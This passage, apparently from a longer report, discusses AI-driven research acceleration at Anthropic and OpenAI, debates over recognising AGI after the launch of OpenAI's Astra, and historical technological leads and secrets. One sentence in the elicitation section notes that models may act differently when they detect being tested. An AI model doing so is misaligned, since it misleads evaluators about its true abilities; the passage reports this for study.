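Some of that gap arises because METR times newcomers. An expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, so a two-hour task on METR's scale could take an insider only 12 minutes. The 80% level is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are too vague for anyone to finish, a model needs to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the example curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this alone cuts the 80% horizon from four hours to one.

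However, Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and a factor of ten for expertise isn't enough to explain a factor of 33. He seems right that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do unaided in real research. His exact multiples are much less certain, because they compare a projection with an adjusted estimate.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers.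 In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The index behind the 1.9 also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending covers more than training compute, so both could be partly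 right.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company might be moving only about twice as fast. A 12-week project might include six weeks of work that AI speeds up twelvefold and six weeks that it can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The project would then take six and a half weeks, which is about 1.85 times as fast.

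### Why the wider economy has changed so little

Outside the AI companies, the effects are harder to find. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 broad indicators that would move if AI were transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such a transformation. Astra had not yet come out, but businesses had been able to use chatbots for more than three years.

One explanation is that the systems fall short of AGI and can do only parts of jobs, so people still have to do the rest. Another is that the systems are good enough but organisations are slow to use them, as they often were with older technologies. Firms may have confidential data that they won't share, procedures built around people, or managers who tried a chatbot in 2023 and haven't used one since.

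Results from the AI companies support the view that the systems fall short. Agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers actually give them, which slow adoption can hardly explain. AI research may be harder than most paid work, which weakens the inference a little, but the systems also did poorly on ordinary freelance projects, in a test that did not depend on firms adopting them.

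Adoption also matters. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. They presumably have much the same models, so a difference in model capability is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap. Some may have more work that suits an agent. But if use varies this much inside OpenAI, a typical insurance company could easily be getting much less from AI than is possible.

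Economic totals can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose AI could do 30% of a firm's tasks and the firm uses it for 30% of those, so AI does 9% of the work. That share would rise to 18% if the models improved enough to do 60% of the tasks, or if the firm used the existing models twice as much.

A better test would be to give each task in a random sample of a firm's ordinary work to both an agent and an employee, with the same files and background. Managers would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. If they accepted the agent's work as often as the employee's across most of the firm's jobs, and the firm still hardly used AI, slow adoption would be the better explanation. If they rejected most of the agent's work, the better explanation would be that the systems aren't capable enough. The sample has to be random because OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that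 researchers chose to delegate, and the researchers may have avoided tasks the agents can't do.

The firm would also need to record how long people spend instructing the agent and checking and correcting its work. An agent that produces a good report after two hours of corrections might still save money, but it would not be working as autonomously as the charter requires.

It would also help to follow similar firms that use the same model, only some of which have reorganised their work around it. Large gains in the reorganised firms alone would suggest that old procedures had been holding AI back. If output instead jumped at all the firms as soon as a better model arrived, without changes in how people worked, the old model was probably the obstacle. Such studies should separate firms that use AI to replace tasks from those that use it to assist people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds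 that employment trends across occupations are correlated with the first kind of use but not the second.

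## How anyone would recognise AGI

A blind comparison of agents and employees would show how much of a firm's work a system can do, but someone would still have to decide whether that is enough to count as AGI, and in 2026 nobody had that job. Executives announced AGI in briefings and posts, and critics answered them on blogs and in the press.

### The claims of 2026 and the replies

Brockman's claim at the Astra launch was his own, not OpenAI's, as Android Authority notes, and he left users to make up their own minds. A few days later he wrote that the AGI era might have begun with this model, the last one or the next one, as Business Today reports.

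Brockman's rough standard for AGI was AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is a lower bar than the one in OpenAI's charter, because it doesn't require the AI to outperform people. In an interview earlier in the year, covered in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there. At Astra's launch, Brockman, who helps to run the company that sells it, treated its skill at operating a computer as the possible start of the AGI era, according to Fortune (2026). But Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, which is some way short of being able to do almost any task.

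Huang, whose company sells the chips, added in the post declaring AGI that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that another 400,000 processors would come online, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI existed, and that time he defined it as an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

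Others had already announced AGI by then. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in January that it was here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it came (quoted in Willison, 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, dated it to the first half of 2026 and credited models from three companies. He said they nearly always gave him better answers than almost any expert he could ask (TechRadar, *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose 2023, so people who think AGI has arrived differ by about three years on the date.

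Altman, who arguably had the most to gain from declaring that AGI had arrived, avoided doing so. He dismissed the term in Sources' interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although by 吴's account he did not go quite that far. His reluctance was not entirely against his own interest, because a company that calls this year's model AGI has less to promise for next year's, and the day before the launch he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had much more capable models coming soon.

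Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, calling the post an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His own standard is a list of ten tasks, including four of the five he had proposed earlier, from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed on odds of 10 to 1, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

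1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about what it leaves unsaid.
3. Write lively short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
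8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* records Marcus's remark on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two. The games in ARC-AGI-3 make the fourth task an obvious candidate.

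*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems fair. Hardly any human could do the seventh, eighth or ninth, and Brundage would still lose the bet by one task if a system did the other seven. But Forrester also thinks Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

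Marcus has a stake too, since he is known for criticising the industry and has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. His concessions are therefore stronger evidence than his objections. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, though he was also pleased to see it building symbolic models of this kind.

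Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, used a much stricter standard than Brockman. He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and offered to eat his hat if nobody could find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support the claim that Astra qualifies, so she does not believe it does. Strictly, her argument supports withholding judgement about Astra, and it counts equally against a confident denial.

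Yann LeCun rejects both the term AGI and Musk's claim. Since leaving Meta, he has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he would also gain if people doubted language models.

Demis Hassabis told Fridman in 2025 that he would check for AGI by testing a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. He also proposed training a model only on what people had written by 1900 and seeing whether it came up with relativity. The search for flaws is the better test of AGI, because almost no human would have discovered relativity either. It resembles Walsh's wager but has a deadline, and the system passes if the experts have found nothing by then.

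### Procedures that could give a verdict

The most consequential test for AGI so far was in a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this definition to documents that OpenAI gave its investors. The test's main attraction is that an accountant could come close to applying it. However, it could wrongly count a highly profitable advertising system as AGI, or miss an AGI that earned nothing because its makers gave it away.

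In October 2025 the companies announced a different procedure, in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), the panel's approval would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside developers through its cloud also lasted only until AGI. OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reasons to object, so it made sense to leave the decision to outsiders.

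The announcement did not name the experts or the test they would use. A bigger weakness was that the panel's role began only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have rejected a false claim but could not have revealed an AGI that OpenAI had not disclosed.

The panel apparently never had to rule. Under the April revision described in OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman confirmed this in September.

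Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has to decide when its questions about AGI are resolved. Its administrators do so by comparing public evidence with criteria they wrote in advance. For "weakly general AI", one system must do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, an award in a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which use common sense to settle what a pronoun means (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the trophy is too big)
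- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The Metaculus question was still open in the summer of 2026, which may have little to do with what models can do. Language models passed 90% on Winograd schemas, one of its tests, years ago. But a model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it, and a laboratory has little reason to spend money on exploring a game from 1984, which the question also requires. A system could far exceed this standard without anyone producing the evidence needed to resolve the question.

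Metaculus requires its "first general AI system" to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine, a much harder test than Jones and Bergen's five-minute one. The system must also follow instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and answer questions in 57 subjects with an average accuracy of 90% and at least 75% in each. A system that could do every desk job in the world would fail if it couldn't control a robot. Even a system that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% in that subject, because Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

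In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Unlike fixed criteria, a vote allows for evidence nobody anticipated, but the result depends on who is on the panel. A majority forms only when the middle panellist is convinced, so if panellists need different amounts of evidence, replacing a few enthusiasts with sceptics could delay agreement by years, even if AI developed in the same way.

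In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, published another framework for measuring progress towards AGI. It draws on psychology and divides intelligence into ten cognitive dimensions (Fortune, 2026). Like the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, it can show where a system is weak. But Google DeepMind also builds models, so outsiders would need to run the tests before competitors accepted a verdict.

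### Why recognition may come late

A system can have an ability for some time before anyone finds how to bring it out. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 is the best historical example. At the time, researchers usually tested models on sums by showing them a few questions with answers and then asking a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to its eight examples, so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gave no examples and only added the sentence "Let's think step by step".

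| Model | Test | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, from Google | GSM8K, school word problems | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| InstructGPT, from OpenAI | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| InstructGPT, from OpenAI | MultiArith, simpler word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |

When tested in the usual way, InstructGPT appeared hardly able to do primary-school arithmetic. Adding a single sentence to the prompt, without changing the model's weights, made it right more than three times out of four on the easier problems. Wei and colleagues also found that writing out the steps helped only the largest models, so testing the idea on a small model would have suggested that it didn't work.

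Developers now train models to reason in steps, so adding the extra sentence helps little. Other settings still matter a great deal, as the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But InstructGPT was nowhere near AGI even with the extra sentence, and the possibility of hidden abilities is not evidence that a given model has them. It is a reason to wait before concluding that a model can't do something, especially if only a few people have tried. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which could make a test overstate or understate their abilities.

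The choice of measure can also hide an advance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored far higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but that its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, stayed at 61. Someone who followed only the index would have seen no progress in September.

People also raise their standards once a machine meets them. Musser describes how researchers redrew the line between human and machine after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots arrived. The Turing test was the most famous standard, but when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, few people took this to mean AGI had arrived.

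Sometimes it is right to raise the standard for AGI. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but Deep Blue played chess well and could do nothing else, so dropping chess as a test corrected a mistake. It is much less reasonable to ask whether a machine can write as well as ordinary people and then, once it can, require it to write well enough to win a Pulitzer Prize.

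Quattrociocchi and colleagues think people have instead lowered the standard. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, but has come to mean good scores on benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of paid work. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure supports them, but Gubrud's older definition was already about usefulness, so an economic standard isn't new. Some people have probably raised the standard while others have lowered it. Writing the criteria down before the next model comes out would prevent much of this, although Metaculus found that criteria can go out of date in a few years.

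If improvement is gradual, there may be no single moment when people could recognise AGI. 吴 reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that people will not find the turning point even afterwards. Brockman had predicted that AGI would arrive in one big moment, but now says it came in bits and pieces.

### A fire alarm for AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI would make everyone agree it was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who each sat with two actors who ignored it.

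Yudkowsky argues that people look to one another to see whether a situation is an emergency, and find everyone else looking calm. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He thinks AI will never provide such a signal. Experts can be badly wrong even about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. After each advance, people can also say that the hard part is still missing.

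The launch of Astra is a fair test of the narrow part of this prediction. The president of a leading laboratory said AGI was here, the head of the most important chipmaker agreed with him, and the model nearly completed a test that every model had failed six months earlier. People still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Yudkowsky's point is that people have no shared way to tell whether such a signal is real, which could be true even if this one was false and the sceptics were right to ignore it.

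Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that fear of embarrassment paralyses people as much as he suggests, and points out that societies deal with many large risks without a single alarm. Evidence builds up, respected people speak out, some groups act before others, and worrying gradually becomes normal. A real alarm also provides evidence that there is a fire, besides making it acceptable to leave.

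Events in the autumn of 2026 support her on this. According to Live Science, safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research. The executives still disagreed about whether AGI existed. Yudkowsky and Grace therefore disagree mainly about whether gradual reactions like these are fast and strong enough. A few months of evidence can't settle that, and companies that call for a slowdown might not slow down.

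### False alarms and what they cost

An agreed signal that AGI had arrived would be of little use if it were triggered repeatedly. In January 2025, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* carried a headline saying that OpenAI's new model had passed the AGI threshold, but in the interview behind it Altman had called AGI "a very sloppy term". That same month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and by August he said the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Later he told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days afterwards he said he had meant this spiritually and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

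Such claims can be expensive. Marcus says that society has bet about a trillion dollars on AGI being close, and if it isn't, investors and pension funds could lose a lot of money. Such claims can also make people dismiss later ones that are right. Goertzel recalls that after earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI had collapsed, anyone in the 1990s who even talked about building thinking machines seemed like a "nutcase".

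But avoiding false alarms altogether would mean waiting for near-certainty, which can be worse. Suppose that preparing for an AGI that turns out not to exist costs $1 billion, and that failing to prepare for a real one costs $19 billion. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the AGI is real exceeds 5%, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. At that threshold, responding to every alarm would make sense even though 19 out of 20 would be false. This calculation ignores that people stop responding after enough false alarms, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher.

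The harm done by waiting also depends on the decision. A school revising its mathematics syllabus loses little by waiting a year to see what AI can do. A company about to release a model that might break into hospital computers can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of AGI. OpenAI had a narrower threshold for this, which a model crosses if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing after determining that the model might cross this threshold. That was about a month before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era.

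## How long past technological leads and secrets lasted

Even a system that everyone would recognise as AGI could go unnoticed if its owner kept it hidden. Earlier technologies give some idea of how long that might last, but three durations are easy to confuse:

- how long outsiders did not know that the technology existed
- how long its first holder was the only one with a working version
- how long it took a rival to have one as good

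A technology can be known worldwide and still have only one owner, as the atomic bomb did for four years. An owner can also keep its secret and still lose its lead, if someone else makes the same discovery without knowing it has already been made.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The public learned that a working bomb existed three weeks later, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, ending an American monopoly of four years and six weeks.

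The project behind the bomb stayed secret for longer. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and around half a million worked on it at some point, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022). It was hidden much better from the American public than from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had a summary of Britain's bomb research by September 1941, and by early 1942 several spies had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, the Soviet spy ring heard of the American project before the FBI did. Soviet scientists also noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed why.

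Much of the physics was public anyway. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw its military uses. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea a year later, but nobody else seems to have had it for years. In January 1939 news spread that German chemists had split the uranium atom, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each realised independently that a chain reaction might be possible. Nobody had leaked Szilard's idea, but after more than five years there was almost no value left in keeping it secret. Joliot-Curie's team published the crucial measurements in *Nature* that spring, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

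But publication did not always spread knowledge. Soviet physicists worked out that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor and published this in a leading American journal in 1940. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. They never discovered their mistake, so they depended on heavy water, which was much harder to get. An American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, helped the Soviet programme only three years after it appeared, once spies had explained why plutonium mattered.

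Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important secrets. Before 1945, a government could spend a fortune on a bomb project and get nothing. Suppose a project costs $2 billion and a working bomb is worth $5 billion to the government. If officials think the chance of success is 20%, the expected benefit is only $1 billion and they should refuse to fund it. If they raise their estimate to 90% after learning that somebody else has built a bomb, the expected benefit is $4.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but the Soviet Union did expand its programme immediately after Hiroshima. No security measure could have protected this secret once the United States had used the bomb.

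The spies supplied much more than that one fact, passing on about 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the bomb tested in 1949 as an exact copy of the American implosion bomb, built with the help of stolen design documents. Sometimes a hint was enough. Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, and had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. When they learned in 1943 that American and British reactors would run on natural uranium, they reconsidered the layout and almost immediately found the right one, lumps of uranium in a lattice.

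Even trying to remove a secret could reveal it. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a report on its atomic bomb project so that scientists would know what they could discuss. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down, but the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence must be important.

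Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building the bomb. Without it, the American nuclear monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. If these informed guesses are right, even a very successful theft shortened the lead by less than half. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. According to Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, uranium seized in Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year, so it may have saved nearly as much time as some of the spying.

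### Hydrogen bombs, satellites and missiles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several such races in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his finding as leads of a few months to a few years. Ord adapts part of Bostrom's table:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
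| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 (bought) | 1985 | 1971 |

The gap between first and second place was short each time, but its length depends on how the technology is defined. The Soviet device of August 1953 used nuclear fusion, as a hydrogen bomb does, but got most of its power from fission. The first "true" Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months if the 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb and three years if it doesn't.

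Espionage helped much less with the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union early American ideas that turned out not to work. The physicist Hans Bethe pointed out in 1952 that anyone who followed them would fail in the same way. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports evidence from Russian archives that largely supports him. Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design in 1953, but they kept working on the stolen concept without success until early 1954. Only then did they find the principle that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in the United States in 1951.

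Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the idea of radiation implosion, which later became part of the hydrogen bomb's design. Soviet scientists did not see its importance at the time, and neither did Teller or Ulam. Soviet spies could not have stolen a working design in the late 1940s, because the United States did not yet have one.

Holloway's article also shows how well a government could hide a nuclear programme from its main rival. The United States had no information about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb until the test of August 1953, though it assumed the work was under way. The Soviet Union also said nothing about its first atomic test until President Truman revealed it three weeks later, after American instruments had detected it. The detection system had only just become ready, and without it the test might have remained secret.

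The race to launch a satellite was much more public. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. The United States put its first satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, just under four months later.

The table puts the United States first for intercontinental missiles, presumably because it counts missiles ready for use. But the Soviet Union made the first successful flight, in August 1957, and the United States did not make a full-range flight until November 1958. The choice of milestone therefore affects which country counts as first, as well as the size of its lead.

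The later columns are weaker evidence of how hard the technology was to copy, because a country may start late, have other priorities, or buy from an ally, as Britain did with missiles. France got an intercontinental missile 26 years after the United States, but that gap doesn't measure how long French engineers needed to make one. China had its first atomic bomb four years after France but had a hydrogen bomb before France did.

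### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and anyone who intercepted the key could read their messages. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, concluded in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related one in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, together with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT rediscovered Cocks's method.

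Cocks's discovery stayed secret for 24 years, but GCHQ's lead lasted less than four. For the other 20 years, GCHQ was hiding only that it had been first. As far as outsiders can tell, it made little use of its head start, partly because the method needed a lot of computing power for the time.

The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages with known differences and studying how those differences affect the output. IBM's cryptographers and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about it by 1974, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, and they agreed not to publish it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. They found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had been on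 IBM's team, confirmed that the team had designed the cipher to resist the attack.

That is a lead of about 16 years over the public, and perhaps more, since the NSA may have known of the technique before IBM did. For most of that time the public had a clue to the technique, because IBM and the government had published the tables of numbers that make the cipher strong, though not the reasons for choosing them. The choice protected the cipher against an attack unknown to critics, who suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

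Both discoveries needed only a few people and little equipment, so it isn't obvious why one lead lasted four times as long as the other. Perhaps it was because Diffie and Hellman were already looking for a way to exchange keys, whereas few people outside government and IBM worked on attacking modern ciphers in the 1970s. This is little more than a guess, since it rests on only two cases.

### Why stolen designs were not enough

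China has had far more trouble copying American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, than the Soviet Union had copying the atomic bomb. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. For comparison, they cite Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906 and made earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had its first equivalent less than three years later. They add that Japan, whose navy mostly used British-made warships in 1905, could commission two by 1912–13 that were faster and larger than their British counterparts.

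Gilli and Gilli argue that copying gives a rival an advantage only if the rival can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how reaches it fairly quickly. They argue that both conditions were much easier to meet in 1910 than they are now. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Adding parts creates more ways for them to interfere with one another, and in a jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

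Some of the know-how is also hard to steal because nobody has written it down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in a file, and tacit knowledge, which they haven't formulated and perhaps can't. A spy who photographs a bread recipe gets the explicit knowledge, but not the tacit knowledge of how dough feels when it needs more water.

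Stealth is a good test of this theory because much of the explicit knowledge was available. Gilli and Gilli recount in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962. Serbia shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, and Russia and China studied the wreckage. China has run a huge espionage campaign against American stealth technology since the 2000s. But by 2019, 14 years after the F-22 entered service, Gilli and Gilli judged that no other country had an equal fighter or a stealth bomber like the B-2.

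China did have a stealth fighter by then, the J-20, but it had underpowered engines and problems with its flight-control software. Software matters more on a stealth aircraft because a shape that hides from radar tends to fly badly. Even adding radar-absorbing material to the American U-2 spy plane spoiled its aerodynamics, and the first test killed the pilot. An aircraft's outline is evidently easier to copy than its engine. The newer Chinese J-35 looks remarkably like the American F-35, but Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that engine problems still limit how often the J-20 can fly.

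Political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli answered that second place may be little use when aircraft compete directly with enemy radar. A couple of badly tightened fasteners can make a stealth jet visible to radar. The Soviet Union may have caught up so much faster in 1949 partly because an atomic bomb somewhat worse than the American one would still have destroyed a city, whereas a fighter somewhat easier to detect may not survive. Radar also keeps improving, so a country copying a stealth jet has to meet a rising standard.

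Tacit knowledge probably does not fully explain China's difficulties. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replies that export controls and intellectual property law also keep China from getting what it needs to catch up. If so, some of the American lead comes from rules that governments could change, though it is hard to say how much.

The bomb itself also depended partly on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology, even if they had the documents.

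Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s American experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design. But they didn't have to build it, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which nobody knew in 1940. Their success shows that keeping the basic design secret could protect little by then, but not how much skill it takes to turn a design into a bomb.

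### Races against rivals who were not ahead

In at least two famous cases, a government feared a rival's lead that did not exist. Many of the scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. But in June 1942, German leaders decided against an all-out effort, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Their experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States gave its own project top priority three months later.

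The fear was reasonable, because Germany had discovered fission and had a nuclear programme that came close to a working reactor in 1945. But the Allies lacked good information about the programme. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied on it so little when they put so much effort into sabotaging the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water. They made a serious attempt to find out about it only after the Normandy landings in 1944, two years after Germany had given up the race.

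The other case is the missile gap. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and some official forecasts were that it would have several hundred within a few years. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, compared with about 40 American ones. These figures come from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the time and had believed in the gap himself. The US Army and Navy had disputed the forecasts, with little effect. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

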